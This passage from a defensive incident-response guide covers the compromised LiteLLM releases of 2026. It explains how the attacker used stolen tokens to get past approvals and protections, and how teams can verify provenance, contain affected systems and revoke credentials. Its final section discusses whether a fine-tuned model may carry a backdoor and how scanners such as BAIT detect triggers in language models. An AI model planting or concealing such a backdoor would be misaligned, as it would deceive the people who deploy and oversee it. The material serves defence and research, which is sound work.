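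4. **Before the release.** The attacker proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch its code from another repository. Nobody with the right to approve it did so. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and pushed the change directly.
5. **21 October.** The attacker started the release with one token and approved it with another. The pipeline built version 1.107.0, signed it and published it.

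The key had been exposed for 136 days before the attacker used it, and the malicious release followed 11 days later. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026) also dates the secret-stealing workflows to 11 days before the release, which matches the date of the first theft.

Two-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check. The token also let the attacker avoid the repeat check that GitHub requests before sensitive changes.

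LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week so that it could publish bug fixes more often. After the change, any two engineers could start and approve a release without the account on the office laptop. This made the attack easier but probably wasn't decisive. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the audit logs.

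According to early updates reported by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, the attacker also used a third engineer's account to delete workflow records after the release. Jensen and Wang neither repeat nor retract this in their narrative of the attack, but they warn that some early statements were wrong, so the deletion is best treated as unconfirmed.

After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release "came from us". Version 1.107.0 did come from LiteLLM's pipeline, but users needed to know whether it was built from LiteLLM's own code.

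### What exposed the October release

The first clue was in the malicious container image's build record, which gave the source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`, according to Help Net Security. A person skimming the record could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that requires an exact match would reject the image.

This worked because the field held the true value. The published accounts don't establish whether the build platform or a workflow step filled it in. If a workflow step did, the attacker could have replaced the value with the genuine name. A team that relies on this field should find out what writes it.

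For the Python packages, investigators could also compare the ready-built wheels on PyPI, the source archive there, and the public repository's tag for the same version. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep compared them.

Git identifies each version of a file by a digest. In its usual format, this is:

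blob hash = SHA-1("blob " + file size + a zero byte + file contents)

SafeDep could therefore calculate this value for every file in the archive and look for the same values in the repository's commits. The comparison doesn't depend on a commit's date or message, which an attacker can copy.

The archive did not match its tag. The tag `v1.107.0` pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC, where the version was set to 1.108.0. The archive was closest to a later 08:50 commit on the main branch, but differed from it in five files.

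Four of the differences were harmless. They added the same line about a README file to the settings of the project's Rust components, and clean LiteLLM releases had the same edit. The fifth was in `pyproject.toml`, which controls how the Python package is built:

```
data = "cook"
```

This line made the build tool copy everything from a folder called `cook` into the wheel. Pip would then install those files in the main package directory. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained the line or the folder.

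The archive didn't contain the folder either. A search of the archive for malicious code would have found only this one setting. The malware was in the wheels, whose list of contents included three extra files: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. A team should therefore compare the wheel with the source too, especially because pip normally installs the wheel.

A mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack, because many projects generate files or change version numbers during a release. Even LiteLLM's clean releases had four edited files. It helps to run the same comparison on two or three earlier releases first. In this case, that would have left one unexplained line in the archive and three unexplained files in the wheel.

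### Checking against expected values

Before a team installs a release, it can write down what a genuine one should look like and reject anything different. For a package with a provenance record, the check has six parts:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The digest in the record is the digest of the file being checked.
3. The expected workflow signed the record.
4. The expected build platform ran the job.
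5. The source came from the expected repository.
6. The source commit belongs to a branch or tag of that repository.

The second part matters because an attacker could put a genuine record beside a different file. Seeing the commit under the right project on GitHub isn't enough for the sixth, because GitHub can also display a commit from someone's fork, or copy, of a repository under the original project's address.

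The comparison should be exact, because a search pattern such as `Berri.*litellm` would match both `BerriAI/litellm` and `Berri-AI/litellm`. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. This is safer to compare than the name, because someone else may be able to register the old name after a project moves.

The expected values have to come from outside the release being checked. A team can save them when it first adopts a package, after comparing several releases with the publisher's instructions. This doesn't help if the publisher was already compromised by then, but it exposes later changes.

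Under LiteLLM's old instructions for checking image signatures, users downloaded the public key from the repository at the same release tag as the image. Someone with owner access could have put a different key at a new tag and signed the image with the matching private key, and the check would have passed. No published account reports that the attacker did this. LiteLLM now identifies each old key by a commit hash, so a later change to a tag cannot replace it.

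LiteLLM has since changed how it signs images too. It replaced its stored signing key on 23 October and stopped using stored keys altogether on 15 November.

| When LiteLLM published the image | What a genuine signature should use |
|---|---|
| Before version 1.83.0 | Nothing, because LiteLLM didn't sign these images |
| From version 1.83.0 until the malicious release on 21 October 2026 | The original key |
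| 24 October to 15 November 2026 | The replacement key |
| From version 1.111.0-dev.3 on 15 November 2026 | A short-lived certificate for LiteLLM's release workflow |

LiteLLM tells users to trust the original key only on images published before version 1.107.0. To apply this cut-off, users need the publication time from an outside source, such as the registry's history, because whoever builds an image can choose the creation date inside it.

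A cautious team might choose an earlier cut-off. The attacker had owner-level access from 10 October and was stealing the secrets available to CI. If these included the signing key, the attacker could have signed other images in the 11 days before the malicious release. The evidence suggests the published versions weren't tampered with. LiteLLM considers all previous versions safe, and Singh reports that the Python packages for 1.106.2 and two test versions of 1.107.0 were clean. A signature on an image from those 11 days adds little to that evidence.

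The newer method uses no permanent key that could be stolen. Its certificates identify the exact workflow, `release.yml` on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`. LiteLLM advises users to check for that full identity, so that a signature from any other workflow or branch fails verification.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release. The attacker changed LiteLLM's real release pipeline, so the certificate would have contained the expected identity. A user would have had to check the source repository as well. Keyless signing is still an improvement, because an attacker has to run a job in LiteLLM's pipeline for each signature and can't steal a key to use later.

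Users can make these checks automatic. LiteLLM's guide recommends the Sigstore Policy Controller, which makes a Kubernetes cluster reject any new pod whose image has no acceptable signature. It applies only to the parts of a cluster that the team has labelled for enforcement, so an unlabelled training area would still accept such an image. If a team lists both the November identity and the replacement key, a signature from either one is enough for an image to pass. LiteLLM therefore recommends removing the key once no running system needs it.

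The example policy in the guide checks only the signer. To catch an attack like the one in October, a team would need a second rule that reads the source repository from the build record.

### Uploads without attestations

A project's earlier releases show whether a missing attestation is unusual. Ultralytics normally published with attestations, so their absence from 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 was suspicious.

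If the last few releases had attestations from the same workflow and a new one has none, a team can make it a rule to block installation until someone has investigated. The rule has to cover each file, because attestations apply to individual files, not to whole versions. An attacker with an old token might add one unsigned wheel to a release whose other files all pass.

There are innocent explanations, such as a maintainer moving to a build platform that PyPI's Trusted Publishing doesn't support or uploading an urgent fix by hand. The source repository can help distinguish these from an attack. A hand-uploaded fix should still have a commit and usually a tag, but the second round of Ultralytics releases had neither.

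Publishers can prevent some of these cases by deleting tokens they no longer use, so that attackers can't use them. PyPI suggests looking for a token that has been idle while releases continued through Trusted Publishing.

### Times in the public log

When a job signs something through Sigstore, the public log records the time. The job's commands can't set this time, and the publisher can't change it later. This makes it better evidence than a Git commit date, which the attackers forged in the Trivy case.

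The timestamp on the log entry should fall between the start and end of the build job. If the provenance for `sorter` lists a build from 09:14 to 09:31 but the log entry is from 16:20, someone may have signed a different file that afternoon or replaced the record. A delay in the signing service could explain a difference of a few minutes, but not nearly seven hours.

Log times are most useful to the publisher, who knows when it meant to release something. An outsider seeing an entry for a new LiteLLM version would have had no reason for concern, but LiteLLM's staff knew that they hadn't started a release at 4:40 a.m. in California. Jensen and Wang report that they noticed the malicious version shortly before 6:00. An automatic message to several engineers for every new signature or upload could have alerted them sooner, provided one of them was awake.

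The shop should set up such a message for its own releases. This takes little effort, and it also covers an attacker who has stolen the shop's credentials and is working from elsewhere.

The log is less useful for finding a poisoned cache. If the maintainers start a release themselves and the job restores a malicious file, the log entry appears when they expect it.

### Rebuilding the package independently

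A build is reproducible if different people can get identical files from the same source, tools and instructions. Anyone can then check a release by building it again and comparing digests. If the digests differ, something affected one build and not the other.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A wheel is a ZIP archive, so it can contain file times and can store the same files in a different order. Compiled code may include the path of the build directory. Different compiler versions can turn the same source into different instructions. To make a build reproducible, a project has to fix the tool versions, sort the files and replace the current time with a fixed one.

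A team can learn a lot from a rebuild even if the digests don't match:

1. Choose the source commit from the publisher's genuine repository.
2. Build it on a clean machine with an empty cache and the recorded tool versions.
3. Unpack both packages and compare the lists of files.
4. Compare the digests of files that the build only copies, such as ordinary Python code.
5. Examine whatever remains, starting with compiled files and package settings.

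LiteLLM's wheels contained compiled Rust code, which could well have differed between machines. But the three malicious files were ordinary Python startup files that shouldn't have been in the wheel, so the third step would have found them.

Before a team starts a rebuild, it has to check the source repository against its expected value. If a team had taken the repository from the October image's build record, it would have fetched the attacker's code from `Berri-AI/litellm`. A careful rebuild could then have produced the same malware, and the match would have looked like strong evidence that the release was genuine.

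The empty cache in the second step matters in a case like Ultralytics, where a rebuild on the project's own platform might otherwise restore the same malicious file from the cache and produce a match. Homebrew's build of Trivy stayed clean in March because it ran elsewhere.

If two independent teams download the same malicious compiler or build tool, they may produce identical malicious packages. A rebuild also cannot detect malware that is already in the genuine repository.

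The shop can rebuild its container images and packages this way, and often its model conversions too. For `sorter`'s weights, it can rebuild and check only the training image, so it has to judge the training run from its records.

Rebuilding a project with compiled parts takes hours of work, so it makes sense to rebuild only a few important packages and run the quicker comparisons on the rest.

| Check | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
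|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature or attestation | Would miss it | Catches it, because there is none | Would miss it |
| Expected workflow and builder | Would miss it | Catches it, because there is no record | Would miss it |
| Expected source repository | Would miss it | Catches it, because there is no record | Catches it |
| Package compared with tagged source | Catches it | Catches it, because there is no matching source activity | Catches it |
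| Public-log times | Would probably miss it | Catches it, because there is no entry | Catches it only if LiteLLM is watching |
| Independent rebuild | Catches it if the cache is empty | Catches it, because no source matches | Catches it if the source is `BerriAI/litellm` |

Comparing the package with its source is the best of these checks for someone with time for only one. It would have caught both Ultralytics rounds and the October LiteLLM release, and it works for projects that publish no provenance. The expected-repository check is much faster and can run before every installation.

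### Records from the shop's own builds

The same problem affects the records the shop uses to clear its builds. Suppose a job installed a malicious package and then wrote an installation report. Malware running in that job could remove the package's name from the report. The report would still look complete, and the shop might clear the build.

Pip may finish writing the report before a malicious startup file first runs, but the report usually stays on the runner until the job ends, so later commands can change it.

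It is therefore useful to sort the records by who could have changed them.

| Record | Could code in the build job falsify it? |
|---|---|
| Installation report or package list saved by the job | Yes, until the job sends it elsewhere |
| SBOM made inside the job | Yes |
| Job log streamed to an archive | It can add false lines, but not remove lines already sent |
| Provenance from an SLSA L3 platform | Not normally, though the list of dependencies may have gaps |
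| Download log on a separate proxy | No, unless the malware also had access to the proxy |
| Push and pull history in the image registry | It may add entries with stolen credentials, but usually can't remove old ones |

A build should be cleared only if at least one record outside the job supports the result. The freight firm can use its proxy log for this. Nine of its 290 builds with full records list LiteLLM 1.107.0, so the log should show that nine of those jobs downloaded it. If the log shows a tenth, that job's installation report is incomplete or false, and its build is no longer clear.

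The 12 builds that inherited LiteLLM from a base image won't appear in this comparison. For those, the firm should check the recorded base-image digest against the registry's history, in case a job recorded a different base image from the one it used.

Stolen credentials also require a cut-off time. If malware could read the shop's signing key at 12:04 on 21 October, anyone might have used the key after that. Signatures from before 12:04 are still good evidence if an outside log confirms their times. Later signatures need support from another record, and a build that depends only on a later signature returns to unresolved status. The same applies to provenance if the attacker could change the platform that generated it.

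The shop should also look for changes to the pipeline. The attacker in the LiteLLM case had to switch off protections on the release repository before pushing the change, and GitHub's audit log for an organisation records such changes. For each release in the period, an investigator can check who changed the workflow file, who approved the change, and whether anyone had weakened the approval rules beforehand. It is normal for one engineer's account to start a release and another's to approve it, but it is worth asking both engineers whether they remember doing so, because the release would look suspicious if neither did.

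Missing records need the same attention. If the logs for one release are missing but those from the jobs before and after it survive, the missing logs probably didn't expire normally. The investigator can check the audit log for a deletion and the account that made it. Until another source supplies the missing information, the organization can't clear that release, even if its signature is valid.

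## Isolating affected systems and restoring service

By the time the freight firm begins its search on 23 October, the malware has had almost two days to send out credentials. Switching off the affected machines will stop the attacker from controlling them and from stealing the replacement credentials, but it won't recover any already stolen. So the firm should isolate each affected system before cleaning it or giving it new keys.

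NIST, the US standards agency, revised its incident-response guidance in 2025 as Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3. The guidance lists results to reach, such as containing the incident, preserving evidence and checking restored systems, and leaves detailed procedures to other documents. For a malicious Python package, this order works:

| Step | Why it comes here |
|---|---|
| 1. Cut network access | The malware can no longer send data or receive commands |
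| 2. Disable the credentials it could reach | The attacker may be using them from elsewhere, where step 1 has no effect |
| 3. Copy memory, disks and logs | The later steps destroy evidence |
| 4. Block the malicious digests | A restart or rebuild could otherwise bring the files back |
| 5. Purge caches | With the block in place, they can't refill |
| 6. Rebuild from a clean base | The rebuild needs clean inputs |
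| 7. Issue new credentials | Only clean systems receive them |

Different people can start steps 1, 2 and 4 at the same time.

### Cutting the network and keeping the evidence

The first step in HackerNoon's playbook is to kill every LiteLLM container and scale the Kubernetes deployment to zero pods. This is fast and is the right choice if nobody can cut the network within minutes. But it erases the containers' memory, which may hold the only copy of the code that October's loader downloaded. On a single Docker machine, `docker pause` is a better first command because it freezes the processes and keeps their memory.

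Isolating the affected pod may not be enough, because the March malware could spread to the rest of the cluster, as StepSecurity also found. According to Jeremy, its background service was disguised as a "System Telemetry Service". A network rule for pods wouldn't cover that service, so the firm should isolate the machines themselves at the cloud firewall and check that existing connections have closed, since some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections. The block must include the cloud's metadata service, because it gives access tokens to programs on the machine and the March malware tried to use it.

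In versions before an April 2026 fix, LiteLLM typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds when its database became unreachable, and Kubernetes then killed the pod as unresponsive. If engineers cut off the database of an affected gateway running one of these versions, they could lose the contents of its memory, and the restart would run the malware again. They should leave the database connection open until they have copied the memory.

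The firm should copy memory first because it disappears soonest, then disks, then any logs that exist only on the machine. A cloud provider can usually copy a disk without anyone logging in to the machine. The firm should record a digest of each copy and restrict access, since the copies contain working secrets.

Starting Python on the affected system is unsafe because it can run the malware's startup file. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* points out that a one-line `python -c` command and a code editor's language server trigger this file just as pip does. An engineer who opens the affected project in an editor to look for malware could therefore run it. It is safer to attach the disk copy to another machine and read the files with ordinary shell tools.

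IT-Administrator reports that, for the October release, LiteLLM recommends deleting the malicious files from the shell and ending the background process that uses the lock file `/tmp/remote_code_loader.lock`. This is a reasonable stopgap on a machine the firm can't replace that day, but only after someone has made the copies.

### Blocking by digest

| Where to block | What it stops | What gets past it |
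|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | New downloads of the package | Copies already on machines, and downloads that avoid the proxy |
| Image registry | New pulls of the image | Images already on cluster machines or in other registries |
| Cluster admission check | New pods | Running pods, containers restarting inside them, and programs outside Kubernetes |

On 21 October, blocking only the tag `v1.107.0` would have left three other tags pointing to the same malicious image. Blocking package versions can also miss malicious files. The security company Xygeni says that the March files stayed on PyPI's delivery network after PyPI had removed the versions from its index. If this single vendor's account is right, a lockfile containing a file's direct address could still have fetched the malware.

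Besides the digests in the advisory, the firm has to block the images from its own 27 affected builds, which won't appear in any advisory. It also has to block the images from the ten unresolved builds until it has dealt with those builds. Blocking by digest can't stop a file that doesn't exist yet. The attacker behind the `agent-framework` releases uploaded a second version minutes after PyPI quarantined the first, so the proxy should also refuse any version newer than the last clean one until the publisher has regained control.

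Most pod requests name an image by tag, which leaves a digest rule with nothing to compare. The admission check therefore has to look up the tag's current digest and write it into the request, so that the machine pulls the image the check approved. Some clusters admit every pod when the checking service is down. The firm should find out whether its own does, and then request a pod with a blocked digest to confirm that the cluster refuses it.

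Once this block works, an engineer can keep one affected pod for examination by removing the labels that connect it to its deployment. Kubernetes will try to start a replacement from the same image, and the check will reject it.

The firm purges the company mirror first, then the runners' caches, saved build layers and images stored on cluster machines. Virtual-machine templates are easy to forget. If the firm saved one on the afternoon of 21 October, the cluster could add an infected machine the next time traffic rises.

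### Revoking credentials and tokens

People often use "rotate" to mean two actions, disabling an old credential and issuing a new one. LiteLLM's March instructions put rotation first, before any inspection of the machine, while its October instructions put it after the clean-up. If the firm issues a new key to a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal that key too. If it waits for the rebuild, the attacker can use the old key in the meantime, and in October the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within hours. The firm avoids both problems by disabling old credentials at once and issuing replacements only to clean systems.

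Disabling a shared key stops every service that uses it, including clean ones. If a clean service is important and the engineers can give it a new key within minutes, they can do that before disabling the old one. They shouldn't delay disabling a key that lets someone publish software or administer the cloud account.

| Credential | What to do |
|---|---|
| Publishing tokens and signing keys | Disable these first, because an attacker could use them to reach the firm's customers |
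| Cloud keys and roles | Disable keys, end active sessions and search the activity log |
| GitHub tokens | Revoke each token, since a new password may leave it working |
| Model providers' keys | Revoke them at the provider, since deleting them from the gateway leaves stolen copies usable |
| A gateway's master key, users' keys and database password | Replace them all |

Identity tokens need separate treatment from stored secrets. A CI job can request an identity token and exchange it for temporary cloud access, and the `agent-framework` malware tried to request them too. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system with this ability "is itself a credential". In the same article, StepSecurity warns that changing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens already issued. A service usually accepts such a token after checking its signature and expiry time,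 without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid.

If the firm isolates a runner at time *i* and its tokens last for a period *L*, the last token the malware could have stolen expires at:

latest expiry = *i* + *L*

If a runner is isolated at 09:40 and its tokens last one hour, access through those tokens can continue until 10:40. The firm can end the access sooner by removing the identity's permissions. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can also refuse all sessions of a role that began before a chosen time. StepSecurity recommends reviewing which workflows can request tokens and which cloud roles accept them.

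The formula holds only if the attacker didn't use a token to create longer-lasting access, such as a new user or key. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM, during its October investigation, found an unexpected account with an innocuous name in one of its deployments. The firm should list every account, key and permission created since the malicious upload and ask someone to explain each one.

Gateway logs can widen the search for exposed credentials, because malware on a gateway could have stolen logged credentials from people who had never used an affected machine. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could copy API keys from request headers into its spending logs and traces. In October, it reported that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway may log.

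After revoking a credential, someone should try to use it from a clean machine and keep a record that it was refused. Both LiteLLM compromises followed incomplete revocations, first by Trivy's maintainers and then by LiteLLM itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM is now revoking every token for every internal system and vendor platform. This is a lot of work, but it makes sense for a company that can't be sure it has identified every exposed credential.

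### Rebuilding instead of uninstalling

Uninstalling the package with pip would run the malware again, and in March it would have left the disguised service in place.

The case for a rebuild is weaker with `agent-framework`. An analysis reported by IT-Administrator found that the malware downloaded no further code and stayed active only while its files remained in the package directory. Deleting the files should therefore have removed it. According to ETN, Microsoft still told users to rebuild their environments completely and said that returning to a clean version was not enough. Following Microsoft's advice is safer, because the analysis covers only what the package did and not what the attacker later did with stolen tokens, and rebuilding a container takes only minutes.

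The firm should first replace its runners, then rebuild its base images, and then rebuild the images that depend on them. These builds should ignore cached layers and install from a lockfile with digests. The firm should also replace the cluster's machines as well as its pods.

Some systems are hard to rebuild. A training machine may hold months of data, and a document scanner in a distant depot may need a visit from an engineer. The firm can reinstall the training machine's operating system, remove any Python packages from the data disk, and then reattach the disk. The depot's router can block the scanner's traffic until the engineer arrives.

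### Stopping a system or returning to an older image

Switching to the last cleared image keeps the outage short and is the right choice if the firm can run that image on clean machines with new credentials. If the firm has no cleared image, or if the system could give wrong answers that hurt customers, it should stop the system and process the documents by hand.

Restoring an older image can reintroduce flaws that later versions fixed. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* later described two critical flaws, fixed in version 1.83.9, that could let an ordinary user take over the gateway or steal its provider keys. A gateway still running 1.82.6 would be free of the March malware but probably vulnerable to both attacks. The firm should check the fallback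 version against current advisories and set a date for replacing it.

### Systems that remain unresolved

The firm should isolate affected systems immediately. For unresolved ones it has to weigh the cost of an outage against the chance that the system is affected:

isolate if *p* × *D* > *C*

*p* is the probability that the system is affected, *D* is the further damage if an affected system keeps running, and *C* is the cost of the outage. Four of the firm's builds are unresolved because one of four runners fetched the malicious package and nobody can tell which. If each runner is equally likely to have fetched it, *p* is ¼, and the firm should isolate a system from one of those builds if *D* is more than four times *C*.

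The firm can only guess roughly at the amounts, but it can rank its systems by the credentials they hold. In March, Comet checked the installation logs of more than 50 repositories and found two CI workflows that had installed malicious LiteLLM versions. The workflows had exposed only test credentials. A system that can publish images needs immediate attention, but a runner that exposed only test credentials can wait a few hours if someone has checked that those credentials don't also work in production.

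The benefit of isolating a machine also depends on the malware. The `agent-framework` malware sent everything it had collected in a single request, so once it has run, isolation mainly protects whatever the machine receives later. October's LiteLLM loader contacted GitHub every hour for new instructions, so leaving an affected machine connected is much more dangerous.

If the firm doesn't yet know whether a system was affected, it can restrict the system to the network addresses it needs while preparing a rebuild. The rebuilt system will be safe to run even if the firm never learns whether the old one was affected, but the firm still has to revoke the old system's credentials.

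### When every model call passes through the affected gateway

Stopping a gateway such as LiteLLM stops every application that depends on it. Delaying the shutdown until the evening gains little, because the firm has to revoke the provider keys that the gateway stores, and the gateway can't make any calls without them.

| Choice | Cost | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all model calls | Every AI feature fails | Staff can do the work by hand for a few hours |
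| Start a new gateway beside the old one | Hours of work without preparation, and a new key for each application | For most organisations with a cleared image |
| Let applications call providers directly | No central logs or access rules, and provider keys in more places | One or two vital applications, briefly, each with its own key and spending limit |

The new gateway needs a new database. An attacker could have added users or changed settings in the old one, so the engineers should copy only the settings they have reviewed.

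Operators should also choose carefully which version to restore. LiteLLM called all previous versions safe in its October notice, meaning they didn't contain this malware. But in September, version 1.100.0 repeatedly ran out of memory at one customer, who saw thousands of failed requests. This happened when a model provider kept failing while Redis, the gateway's temporary data store, was unreachable. Revoked keys and a restricted network could create similar conditions. Version 1.106.2, the last before the attack, includes the fix.

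### What to show before a system returns

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every container comes from a cleared or newly built image | The `imageID` of every pod, including init containers |
| The machines are clean | Creation times after the isolation, and no unexplained services or pods |
| Old credentials no longer work | A refused attempt with each one |
| The malicious files can't return | A refused download, image pull and pod request |
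| Nobody is using stolen access | Cloud, GitHub and provider logs from 11:39 UTC on 21 October onwards |
| The model is fit to use | A separate decision about its weights |

Under NIST's guidance, organisations should also check backups before restoring from them and verify restored systems before resuming normal operation. A backup from the night of 21 October could contain the startup file. Someone other than the engineer who rebuilt the system should review the evidence.

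LiteLLM set a similar condition in March, when it stopped publishing releases until it had reviewed its release process. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, built by a new pipeline with isolated environments.

For the first day after a system returns to service, it should be able to contact only approved addresses. A surviving copy of the hourly loader would try to reach GitHub about 24 times in that period. These attempts would stand out in the log of blocked connections if the system doesn't need GitHub, but they would be hard to spot among ordinary GitHub traffic if it does.

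### Whom to tell

The firm should notify the owners of exposed credentials first, since they may be the only people who can revoke them. Customers who received an affected image need its digest and the time it became available. If the attacker may have access to the firm's chat or email, staff should use the telephone. Anyone who finds another malicious version should report it to the package index immediately. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March and credits them with speeding up its response.

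Some companies also have a legal duty to report under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for "products with digital elements". McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes these as a broad category of hardware and software that connects to a device or network. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the Act's rules apply from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

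The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page places the reporting duty on manufacturers, and the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu adds that organisations supporting open-source projects have reporting duties of their own. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is too broad in stating that "all entities" must now report. The freight firm would probably be a manufacturer if it sold the document scanners to other companies in the EU under its own name, but using them in its own depots doesn't make it one.

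A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security. A malicious dependency fits the second category better. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*, an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. Applus+ Laboratories' *Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations* gives stolen code-signing keys as an example. Because the definition includes incidents that could lead to malicious code, a manufacturer may have to report a compromised build runner before anyone has published a malicious release.

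| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |

Suppose the firm did sell its scanners, and established at 11:00 UTC on Friday 23 October that they contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. Its early warning would be due by 11:00 on Saturday and its full notification by 11:00 on Monday. The manufacturer reports once, through an EU platform that passes the report to a national response team and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The firm doesn't have to finish its investigation first. TechTarget quotes Commission guidance that manufacturers should update their notifications as they learn more, so on Saturday the firm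 could report the builds it knows are affected, then check the others later. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

Companies that only use the affected software may have to report under other laws. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists the EU's NIS2 rules for essential and important organisations, DORA for financial companies and their technology suppliers, and the GDPR for personal data. These laws have different reporting thresholds and recipients, so one report may not satisfy them all. The freight firm is most likely to have to report under the GDPR, because some of its affected pods could reach a customer database. If the attacker accessed personal data there, the firm would generally have 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the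 breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

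## Deciding whether a model can be kept

The freight firm still has three suspect checkpoints, all written by training jobs whose images contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. Nobody has used two of them, so the firm can lock those away as evidence. The third became the document reader, and the firm must decide whether to keep it, go back to an earlier version, or retrain it.

Suppose the October job fine-tuned the September version of the reader on newer documents. The firm recorded the digest of the September weights before the attack, in an archive that the training machines couldn't write to. It can therefore put the September model back into service, or repeat the October training from it in a clean image. A firm without such a checkpoint would have to return to the public model it first downloaded and repeat every training run since.

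### What the malware could have done to the weights

Analyzing the malware usually reveals more about whether a model can be kept than testing the model does. If analysts have read the whole payload and none of it touches model files or training code, the weights saved by an infected job are very probably sound. The `agent-framework` credential stealer seems to have been this kind of malware. The attacker could still have used a stolen cloud key to replace a stored checkpoint or alter the training data, but the firm can check for that by comparing both with earlier digests.

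October's LiteLLM release is harder to judge because nobody knows what code its hourly loader fetched. The loader ran as a background process on the same machine as the training job, though not necessarily inside the process that held the weights. It could have replaced a checkpoint just after the job saved it, or changed the training script before a restart. A digest that the job computed from the weights in memory could reveal a replaced checkpoint but not a changed script.

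Network logs may resolve this. The loader had to contact GitHub and then an outside server to get code to run. If a complete firewall log shows that the training machine reached no unapproved server, the loader received nothing, and the firm could treat the release as a credential stealer. In this example, though, the training machines had open internet access and the firm logged only their package downloads.

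| What the firm finds | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| The malware never ran on a machine that could write to the weights | Strong reason to keep the model, if its digest still matches |
| Analysts have read the whole payload, and it only steals credentials | Strong reason to keep it |
| The payload could load more code, but complete logs show no download | Good reason to keep it |
| The payload could load more code, and the logs are missing | Depends on the cost of replacing the model |
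| Code that changes weights or training ran on the machine | Replace it, whatever the tests show |
| A clean earlier checkpoint exists | Makes replacement cheaper, but is no evidence about tampering |

### What backdoor scanners look for

Because ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, researchers have built scanners to look for them. One of the most practical comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a method that needs only the model's files:

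1. Prompt the model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message, using 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models tend to recite the poisoned examples they learned from.
2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Try pieces of these strings as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable, and change its usual answer.
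4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts, and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden reply. If the model continues with the same text after many unrelated prompts, BAIT flags the model.

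*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a third method, which never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Since all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, the method compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same starting model. The freight firm could supply these, because it has the September weights and the clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task.

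| Method | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 that gave a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test |
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | 153 language models and six kinds of attack, mainly with a fixed reply | Average score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing | Included in the score |
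| Weight comparison by Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both small | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes |

The false-alarm figures come from only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

A scanner's detection rate can also drop when other researchers test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own fixed-reply models and reported detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families. Those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed for each family, so it is unclear what was counted. Another scanner, ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt, had detection rates of 0% to 42% in the same three families.

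### Why a clean scan says little about the document reader

An attacker exploiting the reader might make it misread the bank account number on one supplier's invoices, and probably wouldn't make it repeat a fixed sentence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner's last step also needs a way to score the change in behaviour. For the insecure-code test, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws, but the firm would have to write its own check for misread documents.

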